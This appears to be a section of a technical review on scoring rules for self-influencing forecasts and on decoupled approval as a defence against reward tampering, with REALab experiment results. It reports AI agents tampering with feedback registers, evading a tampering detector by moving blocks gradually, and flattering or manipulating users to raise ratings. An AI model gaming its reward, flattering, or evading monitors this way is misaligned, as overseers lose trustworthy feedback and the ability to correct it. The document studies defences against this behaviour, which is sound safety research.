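If developers could safely score answers that people read, they wouldn't have to erase any answers, and the oracle would learn about the world its users live in. Ordinary proper scoring rules don't make this safe. Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability r that a bank will suffer a run, and publication makes the true probability 0.3 + 0.5r. Only a forecast of 60% matches the probability it produces, and its expected penalty under a squared-error rule is 0.24. A forecast of 100% makes the true probability 80%, but its expected penalty is only 0.20. The newspaper therefore gets its best expected score by announcing that a run is certain, which is 20 points too high and makes the run more likely. In general, a forecaster that can influence outcomes can improve its score by making them more predictable.

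Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that such cases are normal. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, a best-scoring forecast that avoids the extremes of 0% and 100% is almost never self-consistent. They also showed that for yes/no questions, a developer who knows a limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes can design a scoring rule that keeps the error as small as they like, but its penalties are very uneven. At the strength of influence in the bank example, their rule holds the error to one percentage point by penalizing a mistake near 67% about 65 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. Holding the error to half a percentage point raises the ratio to about 4,200. They warn that an AI trained with such a rule may predict much worse where the penalties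 are small. Every rule that gives this guarantee has the same defect, and no rule can give it for questions with three or more outcomes.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model of yes/no forecasts with audits.

These results concern a forecaster that takes its own influence into account when it looks for the best score. Much ordinary training instead collects outcomes, treats them as fixed and adjusts the predictions to fit them. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that repeating this leads to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. In the company example, successive rounds of training on profits observed after the prediction is read move the prediction from p to 1.3p, then to 1.48p and on towards 1.75p. After five rounds, the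 mean squared error has fallen from 19.1 to about 0.1 without any erasures, but profits are about 70% higher than they would be if the prediction went unread.

This method is safe only if the trained system doesn't learn to exploit its influence anyway. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways it might. For instance, the system could search internally for answers that will score well, or developers could keep whichever of several systems scored best.

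Some questions also have more than one self-consistent answer. In Heitzig's startup example, forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would all come true if announced. With repeated training, the starting point determines which one the oracle reaches. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a range fixed by a mathematical rule, so that it has no choice in the answer. For simple probability questions, the range runs from the unread forecast to the self-consistent one that repeated questioning would reach, provided that reactions to forecasts are suitably regular. For the company with an unread profit of 6, the corresponding range is 6 to 10.5, which is too wide for many decisions. The oracle also needs an estimate of how people would react to every possible answer.

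Boeken and colleagues remove an estimate of the outcome's unavoidable randomness from the score, so that making the outcome more predictable does not improve the score. In the bank example, the expected penalty becomes the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability, which is zero for a forecast of 60% and 0.04 for a forecast of 100%. Estimating the randomness requires at least two outcomes under the same forecast, for instance from two similar banks, so an event that happens only once cannot be scored this way. Two outcomes are enough to make honest forecasting the best strategy on average, though the score is noisy.

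Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as the number of Covid cases if officials impose distancing and the number if they don't. If the forecast affects cases only through that decision, reading it changes neither number. The officials get their warning and learn what to expect if they act on it. But only the forecast for the option they choose can be checked. Boeken and colleagues give an example with two options, one that succeeds 50% of the time and another that succeeds 25% of the time. An honest forecaster leads the user to choose the first and has an expected penalty of 0.25. If it falsely gives the first option a 20% chance, the user chooses the second and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19. The lie goes undetected because the first option is never tried.

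One remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen and weight the scores to correct for how rarely each one is. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data. A hospital that uses erasures to score treatments faces much the same problem.

Hudson instead scores two or more predictors against one another. With two, each receives its own score minus the other's. Steering the user to a more predictable option makes the task easier for both predictors, so neither gains. A predictor that lies about the option the user takes scores lower than an honest one. Hudson proves that the user chooses the best option whenever neither predictor can improve its score by changing its own forecasts. The proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities and that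 the user follows a suitable decision rule, such as believing the more favourable forecast for each option. Forecasts for the options not taken may still be somewhat wrong.

Hudson tested this in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Competitive training improved accuracy across all the actions, and the user's results kept getting better. With ordinary scoring, this accuracy rose early and then fell sharply, and the user's results levelled off sooner. No such result exists yet for a complex environment with real data.

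Competitive scoring avoids erasures, but it requires a list of the possible responses to a prediction. That list is easy to write for doctors choosing among ten treatments, but no short list covers the ways thousands of investors might respond to a share-price forecast. If the list is incomplete, predictions can still influence the response. In Hudson's example, a professor who asks about restaurants without specifying the dishes can still be steered towards a particular meal.

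These scoring methods also assume that the score stays correct after people read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead assumed that at least one possible answer would let a very capable oracle escape and collect the maximum reward. Even under that assumption, a counterfactual oracle gets no reward for escaping, but a developer who replaced erasure with a scoring rule would lose this protection.

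In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a predictor that learns from a fixed set of data, with neither its published answers nor their results allowed to affect its training. It could still forecast what happens after people read an answer, but it would have to infer their reaction from the fixed data. The proposal is still theoretical. For example, the step that turns raw text into suitable training data exists only as a list of requirements.

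## Noise and bias when feedback concerns actions not taken

Decoupled approval withholds no answers from users, but corrupted ratings make its updates noisier. Uesato and colleagues designed versions for two common kinds of reinforcement learning and proved that the corruption cancels out on average in both. Their proofs don't establish how many ratings it takes for the corruption to average out.

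### The policy-gradient algorithm

Their first algorithm, decoupled approval policy gradients (DA-PG), repeats four steps:

1. The system observes the current situation, s.
2. It draws two actions independently from its policy π: an action a to perform and a query action k.
3. It performs a, which leads to a new situation, s′. The overseer rates k, and the system receives the rating d = δ(s, k) + c(s′), where δ(s, k) is the overseer's approval of k and c(s′) is the corruption.
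4. The training program changes the policy's parameters by α × d × ∇log π(k|s).

The last factor, called the score, is the direction of parameter change that makes k more probable, and α is the step size. If a and k were always the same action, this would be ordinary policy-gradient training on approval.

The proof assumes that corruption is additive and independent of the query. In other words, the action taken may shift the ratings by any amount, but it must shift the rating of every possible query by the same amount. The average update then splits into two terms:

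E[d × ∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s, k) × ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇log π(k|s)]

The first term is the average update without corruption. The second is the average corruption times the average score, because the corruption c(s′) depends on a and the score depends on k, which the system drew independently of a. The average score is always zero. Weighting each action's score by its probability gives the change in that probability, and these changes sum to zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The second term is therefore zero, however large the corruption is. In coupled training, the corruption depends on the same action as the score it multiplies, so the average doesn't split into a product this way.

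The proof holds even if the overseer doesn't recognize tampering. But decoupling only removes the reward for tampering. If the overseer approves of a tampering action as much as an honest one, training doesn't favour either action over the other.

Without corruption, decoupling adds no noise. The update depends only on k, the action the overseer judges, which has the same distribution as the action taken. A single update therefore has the same average and variance as under coupled approval. This assumes that the overseer can judge an action the system didn't take as accurately as one it did.

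### An example with two actions

Suppose the system chooses between a good action, with an approval of 1, and tampering, with an approval of 0. Tampering adds 10 points to whatever rating the overseer gives next. The policy has a single parameter, and raising it favours the good action. When both actions have a probability of 0.5, the score is +0.5 for the good action and −0.5 for tampering. Multiplying the rating by the score gives the gradient:

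| Action taken | Query action | Rating received | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1 | +0.5 |
| Good | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Good | 11 | +5.5 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 | −5 |

Under coupled approval, only the first and last rows can occur, and the average gradient is −2.25, so training moves the policy towards tampering. Under decoupled approval, all four rows are equally likely and the average is +0.25, the same as it would be without corruption.

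The individual gradients are much noisier, though, with a variance of 13.8 compared with 0.0625 for uncorrupted ratings. The developer has to average about 221 decoupled gradients to match the precision of one uncorrupted gradient.

Training programs usually reduce such noise by subtracting a baseline from each rating. A baseline that depends only on the situation leaves the average gradient unchanged, for the same reason that the corruption term disappears from the proof. The best baseline in this example is the average rating, 5.5, which reduces the variance to 6.25. That is still 100 times the variance of an uncorrupted gradient with no baseline.

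With the best baseline of this kind, the variance grows with the square of the corruption, so increasing the corruption from 10 points to 100 would raise the variance from 6.25 to 625. The noise comes from differences in corruption between episodes. If every rating were 10 points too high, a baseline could remove the whole excess.

The problem also persists as the policy improves. Once the system tampers only 10% of the time, the variance falls to 0.81, but the average gradient falls from 0.25 to 0.09, so the developer still needs about 100 ratings before the average gradient is as large as its standard error.

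### Subtracting the corruption

The training program could do better with a baseline that depends on the action taken. In the example, this baseline would subtract 10 points whenever the system had tampered, which brings the variance back to 0.0625. Subtracting another 0.5 from every rating reduces the variance to zero.

This baseline also leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the query is independent of the action taken. *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018) shows more generally that when an action has several independently drawn parts, such as the movements of a robot's joints, the baseline for one part can depend on all the others without changing the average gradient. In decoupled approval, the query and the action taken are two such parts.

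Under decoupled approval, the estimate of the corruption can even be wrong. If the program subtracts 8 points instead of 10, the average gradient stays at +0.25 and the error only adds noise, with a variance of 0.81. Under coupled approval, the remaining 2 points still turn the average gradient negative, to −0.25.

The developer also doesn't have to know what tampering looks like. A network that predicts ratings from the action taken and the situation that follows could learn that ratings are about 10 points higher after a certain button press. Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, used a similar baseline for a system that assigns jobs to two servers. Random bursts of work affected the system's reward regardless of its choices. A baseline that took the actual arrivals into account cut the variance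 of the gradient by a factor of 50 and raised the reward in tests by 33%. Such baselines can be hard to learn. A recurrent network that took the sequence of arrivals as input brought no significant improvement, so the researchers turned to methods that replay the same sequence many times. The baseline for decoupled approval may be easier to learn if the corruption shows in the situation that immediately follows the action.

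Another way to remove the corruption is to rate two independent queries after each action and use each rating as the baseline for the other, which cancels any shift common to both. In the example, the gradient averaged over the two queries is +0.5 when they differ and zero when they are the same, so its variance is again 0.0625. Two ratings then give the precision that otherwise takes 221. GRPO, a common method for training language models, already compares each reply with others to the same prompt, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Stable Asynchrony*. However, the corruption cancels only if the overseer rates all the replies in a group under the same corruption.

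### The Q-learning algorithm

Q-learning keeps an estimate of each action's value in each situation and usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. In decoupled approval Q-learning (DA-QL), the value is the overseer's approval. The system again draws an action and a query independently, and the rating changes only the estimate for the query. On visit number M to a situation, the estimate for query k moves towards the rating by this fraction of the distance:

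α = α₀ / (M × P(k))

P(k) is the probability of drawing k as the query, and α₀ is a small constant. Dividing by P(k), the importance correction, makes changes larger for rare queries and smaller for common ones, so on average every estimate moves at the same rate.

This only works if no query becomes too rare. DA-QL therefore chooses a random query with a probability of at least α₀ times the number of actions, so every query has a probability of at least α₀ and the fraction never exceeds 1. With four actions and α₀ at 0.01, by the hundredth visit the system queries its preferred action 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. A rating then moves the estimate for the preferred action by about 0.01% of the distance and the estimate for any other action by 1%.

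The minimum applies only to queries. The system still performs randomly chosen actions less and less often as visits accumulate, so it can keep learning about an action it has almost stopped taking.

Uesato and colleagues prove that the differences between the estimates converge to the true differences in approval, but their step sizes make convergence slow. Because the query probabilities must sum to 1, α₀ can be at most 1 divided by the number of actions. Even at that maximum, reducing the average starting error to a tenth takes about 4,400 visits to the same situation with four actions, and about 5 billion with ten. The step-size schedule causes this slowness, not decoupling, since steps that shrink more slowly would still meet the proof's conditions and would learn faster.

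Without the importance correction, DA-QL tends to learn to tamper. The query and the action are independent at any given moment, but both depend on the current policy, which changes during training. In the example with 10 points of corruption, suppose the system draws its preferred action 95% of the time. While it prefers tampering, ratings average 9.5 for tampering and 10.5 for the good action. The good action's estimate rises slowly, because the system seldom draws it as the query, but it eventually overtakes the estimate for tampering. The system then prefers the good action and tampers only 5% of the time, so ratings of the good action average only 1.5. Because the good action is now the usual query, its estimate falls quickly. The estimate for tampering hardly changes, because tampering is now rarely the query, so it is soon the higher of the two again. The system therefore prefers tampering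 most of the time, even though the good action gets the higher average rating at every step.

With the correction, both estimates fall at the same rate, so the good action's estimate stays higher. Uesato and colleagues ran each version of a similar two-action problem 100 times with random starting estimates. The system favoured the good action more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs with the correction, 15% without it and none under coupled approval. DA-PG needs no separate correction because the score already includes division by the query's probability.

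The same confusion could arise if a developer collected decoupled ratings throughout training and fitted a single model of approval to all of them. Suppose an early policy tampers 90% of the time and a later one 10%, and each contributes 1,000 ratings. Tampering then has an average rating of 8.2 in the combined data, and the good action 2.8. This is Simpson's paradox. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2013) illustrates it with two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery had a higher success rate for both small and large stones but a lower one overall, because doctors more often used the other treatment for small stones, which are less serious. In the tampering example, subtracting each policy's average rating before combining the data would restore the right order.

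### Ratings collected under another policy

DA-PG assumes that the query comes from the policy being trained. Developers may want to use older ratings, or have the overseer rate actions that some other policy proposed. They can correct for the difference between the two policies with importance weights. Each rating's weight is the probability of the action under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. If the other policy chose an action 1% of the time and the policy being trained always chooses it, the rating's weight is 100.

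Bottou and colleagues used this method to predict how changes to the Bing search engine's advertising system would affect clicks and revenue. The method is accurate on average, but a few ratings with large weights can dominate the result. If ratings of the rare action average 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the developer needs about 640 old ratings to estimate the new policy's average approval as precisely as one fresh rating would. About six of those 640 would be ratings of the rare action.

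Clipping limits the weights. Capping the weight at 10 instead of 100 reduces the variance by a factor of 100 but biases the estimate, which then averages 0.07 when the true value is 0.7.

Bottou and colleagues instead gave a weight of zero to any observation whose weight exceeded the limit, and calculated how much error this could cause. Suppose the new policy takes the rare action 20% of the time, giving it a weight of 20, and the limit is 10. The estimate then leaves out 20% of the new policy's behaviour. Since ratings run from 0 to 1, the estimate is on average between 0 and 0.2 too low. Only ratings of the missing action can narrow this range. Bottou and colleagues report the uncertainty from missing behaviour separately from the uncertainty due to a small sample, so a developer can tell whether to collect more of the same data or ratings of the missing behaviour.

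In their main experiment, they randomly varied the minimum score an advertisement needed to appear in a prominent position. They collected data on 22 million result pages over five weeks and estimated what effect other minimum scores would have had. Their estimates closely matched the results of a separate test in which the minimum was 18% lower. The uncertainty grew sharply outside the range they had tried. The random variation had no significant effect on clicks or revenue, because small changes in a threshold seldom do much harm. Small changes in a personal assistant's actions may do more.

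Clipping the weights can also lead to tampering when ratings are corrupted. In the two-action example, suppose 95% of the old queries were about tampering and 5% about the good action, and corruption raised every rating by 5 points on average. For a new policy that takes each action half the time, the correct weights are 10 for the good action and about 0.53 for tampering, which give an average gradient of +0.25. If the developer caps the weights at 2, the weighted scores no longer sum to zero, so the corruption no longer cancels. The average gradient becomes −0.95, and training pushes the policy towards tampering again. Subtracting the average rating of 5.5 first changes the gradient to +0.15. A developer who clips therefore needs to remove the average corruption, whereas in DA-PG doing so only reduces noise.

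### Using a model of approval

A doubly robust estimate combines old ratings with a model that predicts approval. It starts from the model's prediction for the new policy, then adds the weighted average of the model's errors on the old ratings, so large weights multiply only those errors. In the example of the rare action, matching one fresh rating takes about 640 old ratings without a model, 100 with a model that correctly predicts 0.7, and about 144 with a poorer model that predicts 0.5.

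The method is called doubly robust because it still works if either the weights or the model is wrong. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) adapted it in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* to human judgements about which of two replies is better. They proved that, with enough data, their estimate converges to the truth if either the preference model or the probabilities used in the weights are correct, but in practice they also clip large weights. Clipping makes the estimate rely more on the model for actions that the old policy rarely chose, and the model has had the least training on those actions.

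Developers using decoupled approval usually know how likely each query was to be drawn, because their own policy drew it. The approval model is less reliable. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) studied such models when they are trained on an early policy's replies and then used to train later policies. As the replies change, the model becomes less accurate, and its scores keep rising but no longer match people's preferences. Even unlimited ratings of the early replies may not prevent this, because a model that cannot represent human preferences exactly will fit them best on replies like those it was trained on.

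They retrained the model on the same ratings but gave more weight to replies that the current policy would produce. This improved results on summarization and chatbot replies. Their guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest weight, and the weights grow quickly because each rating compares two replies. If both replies have become ten times as probable, the comparison has a weight of 100.

### Stale ratings in language-model training

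Decoupled approval lets the overseer rate queries later, while the system keeps working, but training may have changed the policy by the time the rating arrives. Coupled approval with delayed ratings has the same problem, as does much of today's language-model training, in which one group of computers produces replies while another updates the model.

In language models, small changes in token probabilities compound, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or word fragments). If each of 500 tokens becomes 1% more probable, the reply's weight is about 145. If one reply in a batch of 64 has that weight and the other 63 have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 2, meaning that the batch is about as informative as two equally weighted replies.

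Huang and colleagues found that a falling effective sample size reliably predicted when training would fail. In one test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, using replies up to ten updates old. Training eventually collapsed and accuracy dropped sharply, even though they capped the weights at 8. Their remedy is to make the step size proportional to the square root of the effective sample size, and to use a baseline that depends most on the replies with large weights and gradients. This kept training stable with replies up to 128 updates old. On a task that required using tools, with replies at most two updates old, it matched the accuracy of ordinary training in about 42 hours instead of 105.

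Results on simpler methods conflict. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters learned from replies that were up to 32 updates old by the end of each batch. With clipping, it was as accurate as with fresh replies, but without clipping, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 6.3 percentage points. The experiment had only two runs of each method. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell as the number of updates per reply rose to 16, even with the paper's proposed correction.

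Tighter clipping doesn't always help. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) tested far older replies, at a staleness of 1,024, and found that the usual clipping discarded much of what the model could have learned from them. Looser clipping restored fast early learning, but training then collapsed unless the program also skipped certain updates that made replies less probable.

These findings suggest that a delay of a few updates in the overseer's feedback is acceptable, and that longer delays require careful control of the weights. They may be too optimistic for decoupled approval, because Huang and colleagues trained on problems whose answers a program can check, and *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* did too. Corruption would add to the noise, since a weight of 8 turns 10 points of corruption into 80.

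### Actions that raise their own ratings

Better baselines and more ratings reduce noise, but they don't help when corruption depends on the query. Some violations of the assumption are fairly harmless. Suppose tampering replaces each rating it affects with a 10 instead of adding 10 points. Those ratings contain no information, but they don't favour either action on average. In the two-action example, the average gradient falls from +0.25 to +0.125, and training still moves away from tampering. If every rating were replaced this way, the system couldn't learn anything.

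The main remaining source of bias is self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the ratings of queries about themselves. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that its most manipulative replies are its best ones. Suppose that tampering adds 10 points to every rating and another x points when the query is about tampering. If the system tampers with probability p, the extra points raise the average rating of tampering by x × p. The good action's approval is 1 point higher than tampering's, so training favours tampering whenever x × p is greater than 1.

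With x at 10, the tipping point is a tampering rate of 10%. The average update makes tampering rarer below that rate and more common above it, so the result depends on how often the system tampers when training starts. It also depends on noise, because a run of unlucky updates could carry a system past the tipping point. Under coupled approval there is no safe starting rate, since every act of tampering earns all the extra points.

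Uesato and colleagues suggest that a weaker guarantee might hold when self-aggrandizing actions are unlikely enough at each step, but they leave the proof to future work. They suspect this is why decoupled approval can avoid tampering in settings that violate their assumption, including their 3D experiments.

A low starting rate does not protect against flattery, because a flattering query can earn extra points each time the overseer reads one. If flattery adds 2 points and an honest reply deserves only 1 point more than a flattering one, training favours flattery from the first update.

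## Measured performance of decoupled approval

The proofs don't predict how well decoupled approval works for a neural network learning a task from images. Uesato and colleagues tested this in 2020, in what they believed was the first experimental study of tampering incentives in deep reinforcement learning.

### Feedback stored in blocks

The main tests of decoupled approval used REALab, a simulated 3D world for studying tampering, described in *REALab* (2020). Most simulators pass the reward straight to the training program, where the agent can't touch it. In REALab, the feedback goes through a register, a physical object inside the simulated world. Each register in these tests was two blocks, a base and an offset block, and the distance between them represented a number. At each step, the feedback function set the distance and the training program read it, so an agent that pushed or threw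 a block changed the number. Moving the offset block corrupted only the next reading, while moving the base block corrupted every later one.

In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent has a fixed time to collect apples. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. The door opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first.

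An episode counted as tampering if the number in the register ever differed by more than 10 from the number the feedback function had written. This threshold filters out small errors in the physics simulation, but it also misses a deliberate shift of 5 points and counts it as tampering when an agent knocks a block over by accident.

The approval came from a neural network that had already learned the task from the true reward and could predict the return (total reward) after each action. Its approval of an action was the predicted return minus the average prediction for all available actions. The network had been trained on a version of the task in which moving the blocks had no effect on feedback, so its approval neither encouraged nor penalized tampering.

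### Results in Unlock Door

Most agents trained for 8 hours, or roughly 100 million steps, but standard reinforcement learning ran for 24 hours. After training, Uesato and colleagues averaged each agent's results over 5,000 episodes.

| Agent | Mean return | Shortfall from uncorrupted agent | Episodes with tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted reward | 14.8 | – | 6% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 1.0 | 93% | 78% |
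| Coupled approval, policy gradient | 13.4 | 9% | 18% |
| DA-PG | 13.7 | 7% | 6% |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 9.5 | 36% | 26% |
| DA-QL without importance correction | 10.2 | 31% | 19% |
| DA-QL | 11.9 | 20% | 12% |

The uncorrupted agent received its reward directly and had nothing to gain from touching a block, so its 6% tampering rate roughly measures how often a competent agent disturbs one by accident. DA-PG tampered just as often. DA-QL's rate was 6 percentage points higher, and the rates of the two coupled approval agents were 12 and 20 points higher.

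Approval feedback without decoupling produced most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning. Coupled approval trains each action only on its own immediate rating, so an agent gains nothing from crossing the room to reach a register. The coupled agents tampered only when they came across a register on their way to the apples. In one example, the agent threw the register and then continued the task.

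Such an interruption takes little time, which probably explains how the coupled policy-gradient agent still earned 13.4 points while tampering in nearly a fifth of its episodes. Return in this task is therefore a poor guide to the harm tampering would do elsewhere. For example, a personal assistant that manipulated its user in 18% of conversations might complete nearly as many errands as an honest one.

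Each figure is the average of two training runs. Returns differed by less than 1 point between runs of the same agent, and tampering rates by less than 3 percentage points, except under standard reinforcement learning, where tampering rates varied by 20 percentage points across three runs. The fall in tampering from 18% to 6% is much larger than the 3-point limit, but the rise in return from 13.4 to 13.7 is well within the 1-point limit, so the results don't establish that DA-PG collects more apples than its coupled version. DA-PG's return was 1.1 points below the uncorrupted agent's, which is also only slightly more than the 1-point limit.

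Decoupling made a clearer difference to Q-learning, raising the return by 2.4 points. Of that gain, 1.7 points came with the importance correction, which offsets the link between queries and actions that a changing policy creates. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the correction may work less well in a neural network than in a table of separate estimates, which could be why DA-QL still tampered more than DA-PG.

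They also tried a more obvious remedy, training a second network to recognize tampering. They used its output as a penalty and ended any episode in which it judged tampering more likely than not. This detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent that had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of its episodes it tampered without setting the detector off. Its final return was 1.2, hardly better than with no detector. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) objects more generally that penalties work only for tampering that developers can detect, and it's unclear how they would detect a gradual influence on a user's preferences.

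### The missing control

The shortfalls of 7% and 20% can't be attributed to decoupling alone, because DA-PG differed from the uncorrupted agent in three ways. It learned from approval instead of reward, its feedback passed through blocks it could move, and it used PPO, a common policy-gradient method, instead of R2D2, a form of Q-learning.

The study did not include an agent that learned from approval through a secure channel. If a PPO agent with secure approval had also scored 13.7, corruption and decoupling would not have reduced final performance, and the whole loss would have come from approval training or from PPO. If it had scored 14.8, the whole loss would have come from sending approval through the registers. Adding a PPO agent trained on secure true reward would separate the effect of approval from that of the algorithm. For Q-learning, the secure approval agent would be enough,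 since DA-QL and the uncorrupted agent both used R2D2.

Uesato and colleagues trained both DA-PG and DA-QL with the same kind of approval, received through the same kind of register, but DA-PG scored 1.8 points more. At least 1.8 points of DA-QL's 2.9-point loss were therefore avoidable even with decoupled approval.

Two other agents learned by copying a demonstrator's actions through a secure channel, and both scored 14.0. If the demonstrator was about as good as the uncorrupted agent, learning from a teacher lowered the score by around 5% even without corruption, which would account for most of DA-PG's 7% shortfall. This is weak evidence, because copying a teacher's actions and learning from its approval are different methods.

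When the demonstrations also went through registers, one copying agent earned roughly half as much and the other a quarter. Uesato and colleagues attribute the drop to how the registers encoded actions. Each action had a number, so a shifted block pointed to the wrong action. For an approval agent, the same shift only adds noise.

Approval training may itself also hurt performance, because the network's predictions assumed that the agent would go on to act as well as possible, and an agent in training makes mistakes. If a skilled agent needs ten seconds to reach the large apple, the network might approve of collecting small apples until ten seconds remain, but a clumsier agent would do better to leave earlier. Ideally, the approval would reflect what the current agent is likely to do next and would change as the agent improved. Uesato and colleagues thought people might find such ratings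 unnatural to give, and they left measuring the size of the effect to future work.

### Seek-Avoid

The second 3D task, Seek-Avoid, in which the agent collects some objects and avoids others, comes closer to providing the missing control. The approving network had been penalized for tampering during its training, with access to both the true and the observed reward. All the approval agents then left the registers almost entirely alone.

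| Agent | Mean return | Episodes with tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted reward | 14.1 | 1% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 68% |
| Coupled approval, policy gradient | 14.4 | 1% |
| DA-PG | 13.7 | 1% |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 10.0 | 1% |
| DA-QL without importance correction | 11.6 | 1% |
| DA-QL | 13.4 | 3% |

The coupled policy-gradient agent tampered so little that it was nearly an agent with secure approval. It did as well as the uncorrupted agent, so neither approval training nor PPO seems to have reduced performance in this task. DA-PG scored 0.7 points (about 5%) less than its coupled version. Decoupling may have caused this small drop, but two runs of the same agent could differ by as much.

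The Q-learning results are harder to explain. Coupled Q-learning fell 29% short of the uncorrupted agent even though it hardly ever tampered, and decoupling recovered most of the loss. Decoupling may have helped for a reason unrelated to tampering, which is that a decoupled agent can ask about an unfamiliar action without performing it, while a coupled agent has to try it and accept the consequences. Shifts too small to count as tampering may also have disturbed the coupled agent's estimates. Part of the difference may be chance, since the coupled agent's return was the only result that varied by more than a point between runs.

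Tampering in Seek-Avoid also depended heavily on the approver. Uesato and colleagues found that when the approving network ignored tampering, both its own agent and the agents that learned from its approval tampered often. A network that disapproved of tampering prevented it, with or without decoupling. However, their approver could compare the true reward with the observed one, which an overseer in a real application cannot do.

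### A thousand small problems

The largest set of tests used 1,000 small problems, each with 10 situations and 4 actions, so a table could hold the whole policy. Uesato and colleagues generated the problems at random and made the corruption larger than the rewards. An agent succeeded if its true return exceeded 80% of the approver's. DA-PG succeeded in all 1,000 problems, and coupled policy gradients succeeded in 35%. On average, the coupled agent received higher ratings than DA-PG even though its behavior deserved lower ones.

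With no failures in 1,000 problems, the true failure rate for problems of this kind is probably below 0.3%. But an agent that lost 15% of the approver's return would still count as a success, so the result doesn't rule out losses as large as DA-PG's 7% in Unlock Door.

In the two-action problem where the importance correction mattered so much for Q-learning, DA-PG favoured the good action more than 80% of the time in 95 of 100 runs, while coupled policy gradients did so in none. DA-PG failed when its random starting point favoured tampering so strongly that it hardly ever queried the good action. The average update in those runs was still in the right direction, but it was too small to make a difference in the time available.

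### Learning speed

The 3D comparisons measured performance at the end of training, so they don't show any delay that an agent had made up by then. DA-PG's figures would be the same even if it had needed ten times as many ratings as an agent with secure approval, as long as it levelled off within 8 hours. Uesato and colleagues mention that many of their experiments levelled off much sooner, but they don't compare the agents' speed.

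The experiments also used far more ratings than people could supply. An agent that receives one rating per step receives about 100 million in a full run, which would take a person about 14 years of full-time work at one rating a second. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that, because of these sample sizes, their efficiency comparisons "may not hold within many regimes of practical interest".

Even a graph of return over time would not have allowed a fair comparison of learning speed, because the approving network had already learned the task from the true reward. Each of its ratings summed up how an action would affect the rest of the episode, which an agent trained on reward has to learn for itself. An approval agent could therefore learn faster than the uncorrupted agent simply because the approving network was already trained. A fair comparison would count that training, or replace the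 network with human overseers and count their hours.

Approval can work with far less data. Uesato and colleagues cite earlier systems that learned the Atari game Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. They also learned from unrated experience, by training to reconstruct the images they saw. These systems used coupled approval, so we can't tell from them how many more ratings decoupled approval would need if some ratings were corrupt.

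### Experiments since 2020

Nobody appears to have repeated the REALab experiments outside DeepMind, where Uesato and colleagues worked. In a LessWrong post, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues called REALab their internal platform, so other researchers would probably have to build their own version. Later papers have discussed decoupling in theoretical terms. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* treats it as an especially pure form of feedback on the process instead of the outcome, and *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) includes it in a general theory of how to remove unwanted incentives. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on language models and gridworlds (simple tasks on a grid of squares), but MONA rates the action the system takes, so its feedback is not decoupled.

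Newer experiments support the finding that ordinary agents neglect the task when they can tamper. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents were rewarded for keeping an internal quantity near a target, and all 80 agents that could tamper with that quantity directly did so. In one setting, all 20 agents solved the task when they could not tamper, but only 1 of 20 did when they could. In another, the number fell from 20 to none. Even under these flawed rewards, an agent following the best possible strategy would have tampered once or twice and still reached the goal.

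*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar collapse with rewards designed by an automated search. All 20 training runs solved the task when the agent couldn't tamper, but only 4 of 20 did when it could. Near the end of training, the agents used the tampering action in 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from random actions. Counting acts of tampering can therefore understate the damage, which is a reason to read REALab's tampering rates alongside its returns.

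Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, made a cleaner comparison than the 2020 study. Before their agent learns from an experience with a surprising reward, the program trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without it. If the copy trained with the experience does worse by the agent's current estimate of return, the program discards the experience. The researchers compared this agent with one that used the same algorithm, settings and starting network but learned from the true reward. They ran each agent 10 times on seven tasks and reported confidence intervals.

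In tests by Opryshko and colleagues, the protected agent's final performance was comparable to that of the true-reward agent in all seven tasks, and in three of them it reached strong performance sooner. On the three tasks that involved controlling simulated bodies, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as for the unprotected algorithm. The method also needs some initial data free of tampering. The tests didn't include decoupled approval, but adding the secure approval agents to the same experimental design would show how much final performance decoupled approval loses and how fast it learns.

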